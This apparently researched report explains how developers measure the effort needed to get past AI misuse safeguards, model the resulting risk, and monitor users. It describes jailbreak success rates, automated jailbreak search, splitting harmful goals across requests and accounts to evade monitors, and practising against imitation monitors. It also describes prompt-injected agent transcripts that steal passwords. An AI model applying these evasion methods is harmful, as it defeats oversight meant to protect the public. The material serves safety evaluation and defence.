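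A test can report the time spent planning an attack separately from the time spent carrying it out, as an example from privacy research shows. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), testers tried to defeat the anonymisation of a set of search data. They had 93 successes in about 283 hours, or 3.0 hours per success. Without the roughly 98 hours spent on strategy and planning, the figure falls to 2.0 hours. One of their two lines of attack took 32 hours and produced no successes, so a newcomer who already had the plan and knew to avoid that line might need only about 1.6 hours per success. Red teams that test AI safeguards could record their time in the same way.

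### Whose effort the number describes

An attacker's skill greatly affects how much effort a jailbreak takes. In the FAR.AI tests, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The experts did best against the models and in the domains where random search did well, which suggests that they were exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

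If a method of getting past a safeguard is easy to copy, the fastest attacker determines how long the safeguard lasts for everyone. The median misuser's time is more informative when each request needs fresh skill and effort, because the fastest attacker's time then makes the safeguard look weaker than it is for most people. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each tester, which preserves the differences between testers until the developer combines the curves.

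A small red team can also miss a jailbreak that a large public will find. Suppose that ten testers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The team has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If a thousand members of the public then try, each with an independent 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%.

Bounties open testing to more people, though usually not to the whole public. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5, in one of its desktop products, to answer all five questions in a set on biological safety. Testing ran from late April to late July 2026, and applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity. The prize is what OpenAI would pay to learn about a weakness, not an evasion cost. An honest researcher might accept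 it but refuse to sell the same method to a criminal at any price.

AI can also do much of the searching. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This replaces hours of expert work with computing costs, and someone with little skill could run the search if they had the software. As such tools spread, AISI's expectation that novices need far longer than experts may become less reliable. The privacy testers also had help from AI. Their software used Google's Gemini to process about 591 million tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write), and the figure of 3.0 hours per success doesn't include that work. If evaluators report human hours and computing costs separately, it is easier to see when one is replacing the other.

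### What a red team can and cannot measure

Red-teaming is best suited to comparisons. If the same testers attack two versions of a system with the same requests, the difference in time is good evidence of which version takes more effort to misuse. Red-teaming can also show that a safeguard adds almost no delay. If an expert gets past the refusals in 10 minutes with a public method, the developer can conclude this without knowing anything about its monitors.

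The risk of exposure is much harder to test. Testers have permission to attack the system and don't fear the police, so a ban makes them lose some recorded time or part of a bonus, whereas a real misuser may have to risk their own name or find another identity. For identity checks, Clymer and colleagues propose a separate red team, with experts estimating the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. Public measurements are scarce. AISI has tested whether AI agents can pass know-your-customer checks as part of its research on self-replication, but its published scores combine several simplified tasks and don't show how much time or money it takes to pass an identity check or replace a banned account.

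Some friction also applies only to accounts that monitoring has flagged. For example, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Testers with ordinary accounts would therefore underestimate how hard misuse is for someone OpenAI already suspects, but the extra difficulty exists only if monitoring identifies the right accounts.

The timing calculation uses days, so hours of effort also have to be converted into days. The five-day project described earlier had a 10% chance of being noticed each day and a four-day response. Suppose a red team reports that evading the safeguards adds seven hours of work. A determined person who does that work in a single day finishes the project in six days, and the chance of stopping it rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Someone who can spare only an hour each evening finishes in twelve days, and the chance rises to 0.57.

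The hours also don't show how many suspicious attempts a monitor could have noticed. Clymer and colleagues already have the system notify testers whenever it would have banned them. If a developer published these would-be bans and their dates alongside the hours, readers could see how much of the delay the monitors could have used.

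## Turning added effort into an estimate of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model may know from its red team that a novice needs about 80 hours to get past the safeguards. It still has to estimate how many harmful projects those 80 hours would prevent. That depends on how long people would keep trying, how much the model would speed them up and how much damage they would do if they succeeded. Clymer and colleagues combine these factors in an "uplift model". **Uplift** is the risk of harm that an AI system adds, compared with a world in which it is not available.

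### Testing refusals and bans separately

A figure like 80 hours comes from more than one test. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests the components separately and combines the results.

In the main evaluation, testers keep working after the system tells them they would have been banned, but the developer adds a time penalty to their total. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by measuring what it takes to regain access after a ban.

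Suppose a tester spends 32 hours getting 60 requests fulfilled and would have received six bans in that time. If the second team finds that each ban takes eight hours to overcome, the total is 32 + 6 × 8 = 80 hours, or ten working days. Six of those days would disappear if the monitoring layer didn't detect the misuse or the company didn't act on it.

Using the same penalty for every ban is a simplification, because the fourth replacement account may be much harder to get than the first. A replacement may also cost money rather than time. The uplift model measures everything in time, so the developer has to convert that money into time.

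The timing of repairs to the safeguards also needs adjusting for the test. With only daily retraining, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request fulfilled before the next repair. The developer's experts think a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer runs the repair after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the test provides little information about the repairs. The developer can then give each of several testers a different variation of one successful jailbreak and track what happens.

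### The uplift model

The model has seven inputs, and the red team measures only one of them:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time a misuser will invest in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) | Experts on the threat |
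| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t, with no assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the assistant without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

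T is the misusers' **willingness to pay**, expressed in time. It is a distribution because some people would give up after a week and others would continue for a year. (T and R had different meanings in the earlier timing formula. Here R stands for risk, measured as expected damage per year.)

The risk without the assistant is:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

For each possible length of time, the integral multiplies the share of people who would invest that long by their chance of success, and then adds up the results. The risk with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

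R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none

The remaining task is to find p_post, the success curve with safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues get it by shifting the curve for the unprotected assistant to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice makes r requests in r/Q days and has some chance of success by then. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days to the time the novice needs to reach the same chance.

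The paper's equation for R_none appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, where the definition requires p_none. Experts estimate p_none as part of the paper's method, but none of its equations use it. With p_pre, U would compare the assistant with and without safeguards, so any delay would make the "uplift" zero or negative. The version above uses p_none.

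### A worked example

Suppose the project with 60 answers takes a novice 40 working days alone, or 20 days when getting three answers a day from an unprotected assistant. Ten people start the project each year, everyone who puts in the required days succeeds, and each success causes $100 million of damage. The number of days people are willing to work follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, so the share willing to work at least t days is e^(−t/20). All these numbers are illustrative.

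| Situation | Days needed | Share who finish | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 13.5% | $135 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 36.8% | $368 million | $233 million |
| Safeguards that cost 10 days to evade | 30 | 22.3% | $223 million | $88 million |
| Safeguards that cost 20 days to evade | 40 | 13.5% | $135 million | 0 |

The first ten days of evasion reduce expected damage by $145 million, and the next ten reduce it by $88 million. If the first ten days are those from the red-team example, six of them come from bans. If the monitoring failed but the refusals stayed as strong, the project would take 24 days, 30.1% of people would finish, and the uplift would rise from $88 million to $166 million.

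If evasion takes 20 days, the uplift is zero because misusers lose as much time as the assistant saves them. If it takes 30 days, the equation gives a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the assistant made the world safer. That could happen if misusers wasted weeks on evasion, but many would notice that they were better off working without the assistant, so it is more cautious to set the minimum estimate at zero.

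The result is quite different when novices can't complete the project alone, because R_none is then zero and everyone who finishes counts towards the uplift. If evading the safeguards takes ten days, the uplift is $223 million, and if it takes 20 days, the uplift is $135 million. Each further ten days removes 39% of what is left, so the uplift never reaches zero.

The choice of comparison also matters when other companies offer similar assistants. Suppose one of those assistants lets a novice finish in 25 days. Then 28.7% of people would finish without the new assistant, and five days of evasion would be enough to bring the new assistant's uplift to zero. Expected damage would still be $287 million a year. A low uplift can therefore result from competitors' weak safeguards rather than the strength of the company's own.

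### How long misusers will persist

The mean of 20 days was an assumption, and developers have little evidence with which to replace it. The next table keeps everything else the same and varies the mean:

| Mean willingness to pay | Finish with no assistant | Finish with no safeguards | Finish with 10 days of evasion | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.03% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 88% |
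| 10 days | 1.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 73% |
| 20 days | 13.5% | 36.8% | 22.3% | 62% |
| 60 days | 51.3% | 71.7% | 60.7% | 54% |
| 200 days | 81.9% | 90.5% | 86.1% | 51% |

The proportion of uplift removed falls fairly slowly as people become more patient, but the number of projects prevented rises and then falls. Ten days of evasion stop about 15 in every 100 people when mean patience is 20 days, but fewer than two when it is five days and about four when it is 200. Friction stops only people whose limit is between 20 and 30 days. When people are very impatient, most would have failed anyway, and when they are very patient, most still finish.

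Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about export controls and cloud access rules: raising the cost of a dangerous capability affects those who find it barely worth acquiring. Sytsma adds that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall over time, so a fixed control gradually weakens. In the uplift model, a developer would have to keep re-estimating both the evasion time and the number of days a novice needs without its assistant.

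A modest error in the mean can change a release decision. Suppose the developer has promised to keep uplift below $100 million a year. With ten days of evasion, uplift is $88 million if the mean is 20 days, which is within the limit, and $104 million if the mean is 30 days, which exceeds it. If the limit were $110 million, the developer wouldn't need to know the mean, because uplift in this example peaks at about $105 million whatever the mean is.

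But that reassurance depends on the exponential shape. If every misuser were willing to work for exactly 35 days, all of them would finish a 30-day project and none would finish a 40-day one, so the uplift would be $1 billion.

Patience may also correlate with skill. Suppose half the people who start are willing to spend a mean of 38 days on the attempt and the other half a mean of two days, which keeps the overall average at 20. If everyone needs ten days to evade the safeguards, the uplift is $53 million. If the patient half needs two days and the impatient half needs 18, the uplift doubles to $106 million, but a developer that reports only average evasion time would miss the increase because the average is still ten days.

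### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that the model overestimates risk rather than underestimating it:

1. A novice can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on the project, which is long enough to count as an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
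3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and simply spend longer on them.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The assumption about time matters most for friction, and it can be wrong in either direction. It makes the model overestimate risk when people fear being caught. A ban in the model only delays the misuser by eight hours, even if the company also reports them to the police. A developer could correct for this by estimating separately how many people a police report would stop. Multiplying the result by the chance of interruption from the timing formula would wrongly reduce the risk twice for the same ban, because that formula treats a closed account as the end of the project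 and the uplift model has already counted it as a delay.

The model underestimates risk if an assistant does more than save time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack in which AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. None of the four was consistently the main source of added risk. This suggests that saving time is only part of what AI does for an attacker, although the results rest largely on estimates by simulated experts and are about cyberattacks rather than the biological project in Clymer and colleagues' example. If the assistant in the worked example also doubled the damage per success, 20 days of evasion would no longer remove the uplift. The same 13.5% would finish with or without the assistant,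 but expected damage with it would be $271 million a year instead of $135 million.

The number of attempts probably isn't fixed either. A capable assistant may attract people who would never have started alone, while a reputation for strict safeguards may deter some of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, divides potential attackers into three groups by scientific training. Its scenario with more capable AI doubles the share who would try in a given year in each of the two less specialised groups, and leaves it unchanged for biologists with doctorates.

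*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats the attacker's effort as a choice. In its game, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing them after an attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search, taking that spending into account. The defender can look for the cheapest combination that makes attacking not worth the effort. The uplift model omits this deterrent effect, because its safeguards lengthen attempts but never reduce how many people start. The game assumes that the attacker knows roughly how good the defences are, which may describe a professional criminal better than a novice.

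If ten people each have a 22.3% chance of finishing, the expected number of successes is 2.2 whether or not their attempts are independent. But if all ten rely on the same jailbreak, they may all succeed in one year and all fail in the next. For harms on the scale of an epidemic, a company would also want to know the chance of a very bad year. If people learn from one another's attempts, each person's chance of success rises, and the estimated average will be too low.

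The two-week minimum is reasonable for a project that takes 20 days but becomes a problem as assistants improve. If a stronger model shortened the project to ten days, people who finished and stopped would not count as having made an attempt. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

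The estimate assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order, but they can adapt. Someone who finds that the assistant strongly resists a few of the 60 requests may look for those answers elsewhere. The red team's figure would then be accurate for the full set of requests, but not for the task the misuser had to complete. If looking elsewhere reduces the delay from ten days to six, 27.3% of people finish rather than 22.3%, and the uplift rises from $88 million to $137 million.

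Clymer and colleagues want the number of answers per day to be an upper bound so that the estimate is cautious. This works in the red-team test, where a higher limit lets testers collect more answers between repairs. In the equation for p_post, however, it can make the estimate less cautious. If p_pre stays the same, a higher Q means that the novice makes more requests in the same number of days and so has more refusals to get past. For service B in the earlier comparison, where finding a method took one hour and each request took 30 minutes, raising Q from three to six over 20 days would increase the estimated delay from 31 hours to 61. A cautious developer therefore needs to check the two uses of the number separately.

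The limit also matters if people can save answers for later. With a repair after every three answers, the tester's 32 hours might be 20 separate searches of about an hour and a half each. A misuser who already knew most of the questions would gain a lot from getting more than three answers before the next repair. The best argument for the assumption is that a novice often can't know in advance what will go wrong, but this applies better to troubleshooting than to planning.

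### From the estimate to a safety case

The uplift estimate is one piece of evidence in the safety case, which Clymer and colleagues build from nested claims. In simplified form, the developer has to show that:

1. only one route to harm is serious enough for the assistant to push risk above the developer's stated threshold;
2. the risk through that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures;
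3. the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is available.

The uplift model supports the claim about risk through the chosen route. To rely on it, the developer must show that the red team's requests represent the real project, that the testers are at least as capable as novices, that it has not overestimated the effort a ban adds, and that the AI model behaves in tests as it does in use. The developer must also show that it can correct a dangerous deployment within a month, before risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues support the one-month limit with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail.

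The risk estimate depends heavily on the claim that only one route matters. If the assistant is also useful for a second dangerous project, a low estimate for the first doesn't cover the risk from the second. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when there are many routes, the developer could test a representative harm that is especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If users can't get help with that, they probably can't get help with the rest.

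Much of the evidence is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the set of requests is representative, whether the six assumptions are conservative and what values most of the inputs should take. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but still consider it more helpful than no model. They advise caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that making every assumption pessimistic could lead to "crying wolf", with evaluations that burden companies without good reason.

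*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, lists the paper among work that it says has not been formally peer reviewed. This is common in such a fast-moving field and doesn't mean the equations are wrong, but it may help explain why a misprint in one of them wasn't caught.

### Other estimates of misuse risk

Later work mostly models the route to harm in more detail and covers the safeguards less. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the study of cyberattacks, aims to map all the ways a model could cause harm, whereas a safety case follows one line of argument. The paper treats risk models and safety cases as complementary, because a safety case can use a risk model's results as evidence.

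Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full access to the AI's capabilities, reasoning that determined people could still get past the safeguards of leading models. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access. This treats a safeguard as stopping some people but not others, while Clymer and colleagues treat it as delaying everyone.

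The two approaches can give the same result, but only for a given level of patience among misusers. In the worked example, a safeguard that takes ten days to evade leaves 38% of the uplift, as would a block that fails for 38% of people and completely stops the rest. If misusers' mean patience were five days, the same friction would be equivalent to a block that fails for 12% of people, and if it were 200 days, to one that fails for 49%. A developer that converts friction into a fixed probability of access would therefore have to redo the conversion for each kind of misuser.

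Righetti estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters, covering how many people could carry out each stage, how many would try and how much harm would follow. Righetti puts the current risk at 0.15% a year. It rises to about 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to produce a virus and also helps attackers plan, and no new safeguards are added. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.6%.

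This model has a separate parameter for the share of attackers who are caught or stopped, so it shows the contribution of detection more clearly than the uplift model, where detection appears only as time lost to bans. If better monitoring raised the share stopped in one group from a third to two-thirds, the risk from that group would halve, however long its members were willing to work. But the model has no parameter for evasion time, so a red team's result has no obvious place in it.

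A more direct approach is to ask experts what safeguards would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards against jailbreaks and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

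Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the measures remove almost 90% of the uplift. But the experts judged the measures as a package, so the 90% can't be credited to AI safeguards alone. The package includes order screening, which acts at a later stage of the project and would also affect people who had got everything they wanted from the model. Another reason for caution is that most participants expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts who misjudged the pace of AI may still be right about safeguards, but the survey can't be used to check this.

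Greater ability also doesn't translate directly into greater risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts about a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work. Forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. In the uplift model, a fivefold increase in everyone's chance of success would multiply the risk by five. These results don't necessarily conflict, because outbreaks can have causes that AI doesn't affect and laboratory skill is only one part of a project. But a developer shouldn't feed results from a laboratory trial directly into p_pre.

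*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and finds weaknesses that most of these models share. The models usually treat their inputs as independent, although this is rarely justified, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Most models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting. Nobody can check the results against real cases, because the catastrophes being modeled haven't happened.

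They propose building several models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold across them. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still show the same safeguard reducing it most. Jackson and colleagues think this can be enough for choosing between safeguards, while a claim that risk is below a threshold may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound. The company in the worked example can therefore justify spending its next million dollars on monitoring more easily than it can justify a claim that uplift is under $100 million.

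## Monitoring: whether misuse is seen, and seen in time

The timing formula used a single number, q, for the daily chance that monitors notice a harmful project. In practice, that chance depends on how much of a user's activity a monitor examines at once, how many suspicious attempts the user makes, and how many honest users trigger the same alerts.

### What each kind of monitor covers

| What the monitor examines | What it can detect | When it can report |
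|---|---|---|
| One message or answer | A request that is openly harmful | Within seconds, often before the user has the answer |
| A whole conversation | A harmful goal that emerges over several messages | During the conversation, once the pattern is clear |
| One account over time | A project spread over many conversations | After days or weeks, once enough evidence has built up |
| Several accounts together | A project divided among accounts, or a method that people share | Once enough related activity has built up across accounts |

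Message checks are the fastest form of monitoring and can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a quick classifier screens every conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity or biology content, and a slower model then assesses whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Other classifiers read the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer until a separate check has finished.

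Checks on individual messages can miss requests that are dangerous only in combination. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had reportedly asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses this case to introduce a test of how well classifiers recognise the parts of a harmful question when each part looks harmless.

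The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on questions that had been split up. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

### Keeping track of a user's history

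Brown and colleagues then gave the classifiers access to each user's earlier requests. The simplest version checked the user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It worked well when around half of them were harmful, but failed when the harmful requests were followed by so many harmless ones that they were no longer among the most recent. A better version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and rechecked them whenever a new request arrived.

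This memory raised the AUC of the specially trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at recognising a pattern across many requests. A history of mostly harmless requests still led to many more false alarms with every classifier.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three monitors on 336 test cases. A monitor that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks. One that picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history found 72.0%, and the paper's own system, also called Magnet, found 75.0%.

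Magnet keeps an inventory instead of a list of suspicious messages. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model records which of those components the AI's answers have supplied, as a row of ones and zeros. If v₁ is the row for the first session, v₂ the row for the second and so on, the user's inventory is:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

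A component that appears once stays in the inventory permanently, and repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components needed for any one attack.

That share also determines how late the flag comes. If an attack has eight components and the threshold is half, the user has four of them before Magnet flags anything. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but flag more honest people, since a web developer may also need a login page and code that sends email. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. Isak and Dressman tested it on two kinds of harm, with all of a user's activity under one ID.

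An account's history is less useful if the user has several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

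Their own monitor is designed to do this during the attack. It scores each new request for suspiciousness and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the worst examples together and assesses whether they belong to one harmful project. This noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and a standard monitor caught 55%, with each wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of attacks, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. On the study's main timing measure, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect an attack, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor, but an attacker could still get a lot done in 25 steps.

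### How friction gives monitors more to find

The timing formula also works with suspicious attempts instead of useful days, as long as monitors flag each attempt independently. Even a monitor that catches only 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of flagging at least one if a project takes ten attempts, and about a 92% chance if refusals force the user to make fifty.

The calculation fails if the monitors miss repeated attempts for the same reason. Suppose that half of misusers use a method the monitors never detect, while each attempt by the other half has a 10% chance of being flagged. The average is still 5% per attempt, but after fifty attempts each, only about half of the misusers have been flagged. The figure is still about half after five hundred attempts, because the rest keep using the undetected method. An evaluator who knows only the average flag rate can't distinguish this situation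 from one in which every attempt has a 5% chance of being flagged.

Six red-teamers attacked Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This was also true of ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variations of the same method even after switching accounts. Within a single conversation, the flag rate rose at first and then levelled off. Fifty attempts in one conversation may therefore give a monitor much less chance of catching misuse than fifty independent attempts would.

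Friction helps monitoring only if the company records users' failed attempts. Magnet counts the components a user has obtained, so it leaves out refused requests. This is reasonable for estimating how close someone is to causing harm, but it discards the evidence that friction produces. A company that wants both the estimate and this evidence would need to log refusals separately.

### Preventing users from learning by trial

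A user who can see which attempts set off the monitors can change tactics until nothing does. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 Redwood Research proposal written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, aims to prevent this by having the AI company ban users before they have made many attempts. They should then not be able to learn by trial and error which countermeasures they have passed.

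For dangerous biology, Greenblatt suggests removing the relevant data from the company's main model and offering a separate biology service to people who submit identification such as a passport. A varied group of AI monitors would check the requests and answers. Some monitors would see only part of the text, so a trick that fools one is less likely to fool them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious cases. If they confirmed even one attempt at bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban anyone who attempts a jailbreak.

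The monitors don't have to be very good for this to work. Greenblatt supposes that a catastrophic project needs 100 requests and that the company can afford to have people read 0.1% of all requests. If the monitors have just a 5% chance of picking out each harmful request, the chance of catching the user before the project is complete is 99.4%.

That result depends heavily on the number of requests. Greenblatt acknowledges that between one and 30 exceptionally good answers might be enough, although he doubts that this kind of help would make much difference. If each request has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching someone is 79% if they need 30 answers and 40% if they need ten. These figures also assume that the experts read each flagged request immediately.

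Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each project, the monitors would miss about one on average if people attempted 200. Greenblatt proposes that the company shut down the biology service or make the monitoring substantially more reliable if more than three investigations are open at once.

Misusers could also build an imitation of the monitoring system from open models and practise on it without being interrupted by bans. Greenblatt would allow red teams to do this and look for methods that carry over to the real system. The proposal therefore works best if the real monitors differ from anything available outside the company.

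Secrecy also conflicts with some kinds of friction, because a user who is refused knows that something went wrong. Flagging the request silently avoids this but lets the answer through. Greenblatt suggests that a company might block or reroute the most suspicious 2% of requests while humans read only the top 0.2%, and accepts that this would let users experiment to some extent. One compromise is to show the refusal but not whether it has triggered a review of the account, so that users who learn to get past the model don't also learn how to avoid the reviewers.

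Honest users have good reasons to object to a system that bans people without warning. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that one user claimed OpenAI had banned them under its cyber abuse rules for using its coding tool to examine Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that reverse engineering alone should not lead to a ban, and described the blocks as largely accidental. Google's approach differs from Greenblatt's. In a 30 November 2026 statement included in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google said it would warn users who broke the rules of its AI services before disabling their access. A warning lets honest users stop or explain themselves, but it also gives misusers a chance to adapt.

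### Ten misusers among ten million users

A more basic difficulty is that honest users far outnumber misusers. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of whom are misusing it. Its monitors have a **recall** of 90%, meaning they flag 90% of misusers, and a **false-positive rate** of 0.1%, meaning they wrongly flag one honest user in a thousand. They would flag nine misusers and about 10,000 honest users, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

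Reviewers then have to find the nine. At ten minutes per review, ten full-time reviewers need about 21 working days to get through the list, so a five-day project will usually be over before they reach it. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about one in a million.

Laboratory results can look much better than this because attacks make up a much larger share of the test cases. Isak and Dressman's session-by-session monitor was right in 96.2% of the cases it flagged, but their test set was balanced between attacks and other cases. If that means half were attacks, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the rest. Among ten million users, that performance would mean around 180,000 false flags and four or five correct ones. The simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one is more realistic, but the example here has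 a million honest users for each misuser. Brown and colleagues also found that their monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew.

Restricting access with an identity check can make monitoring far more practical, even if the check keeps out no misusers. Suppose only 20,000 people pass the check for a biology service, and all ten misusers are among them. The same monitors now flag about 20 honest users and nine misusers, so one reviewer can read all the cases in a day.

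Counting flags per account also helps. With Greenblatt's false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, an honest person who sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. If the company reviews only accounts with two or more flags, that chance falls to about 0.5%, while the chance of catching a misuser with 100 harmful requests falls only from 99.4% to 96.3%. Waiting for the second flag delays detection, on average from the misuser's 20th request to the 40th.

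This calculation also assumes that flags are independent, which may be even less realistic for honest users than for misusers. A virologist may set off the same false alarm every day, and counting flags would make them look more suspicious.

### Whether the flag comes at the right moment

Most tests of monitors measure whether they flag a harmful conversation, but not when. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested both, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email.

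The transcripts cover two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction comes from outside, for example in an email that the agent reads, and the user may be the victim. The collection contains:

- 1,165 decomposition transcripts, of which 582 are harmful and 583 are harmless;
- 582 transcripts with harmless requests mixed in among the harmful ones;
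- 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request;
- 2,828 prompt injection transcripts, including some in which the agent ignores the injected instruction.

For each harmful transcript, the researchers defined a **harm window**. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one example, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email. The agent then collects the passwords that come back, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection.

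Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. These differed in how much of the transcript they received and in whether they judged what the user was asking for or what the agent was doing. For the main comparison, the researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The table gives results for four monitors on decomposition attacks, all using Google's Gemma 4 model:

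| Monitor | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts relevant passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

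Of the four monitors, the one with the highest AUC had the worst timing. It was also close to guessing on prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.52. The version that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.99 on prompt injection, and 95% of its first flags fell inside the window.

Almost all of the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Monitors often flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of 21 cases the researchers examined, the conversation contained nothing harmful before the flag. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors in that comparison.

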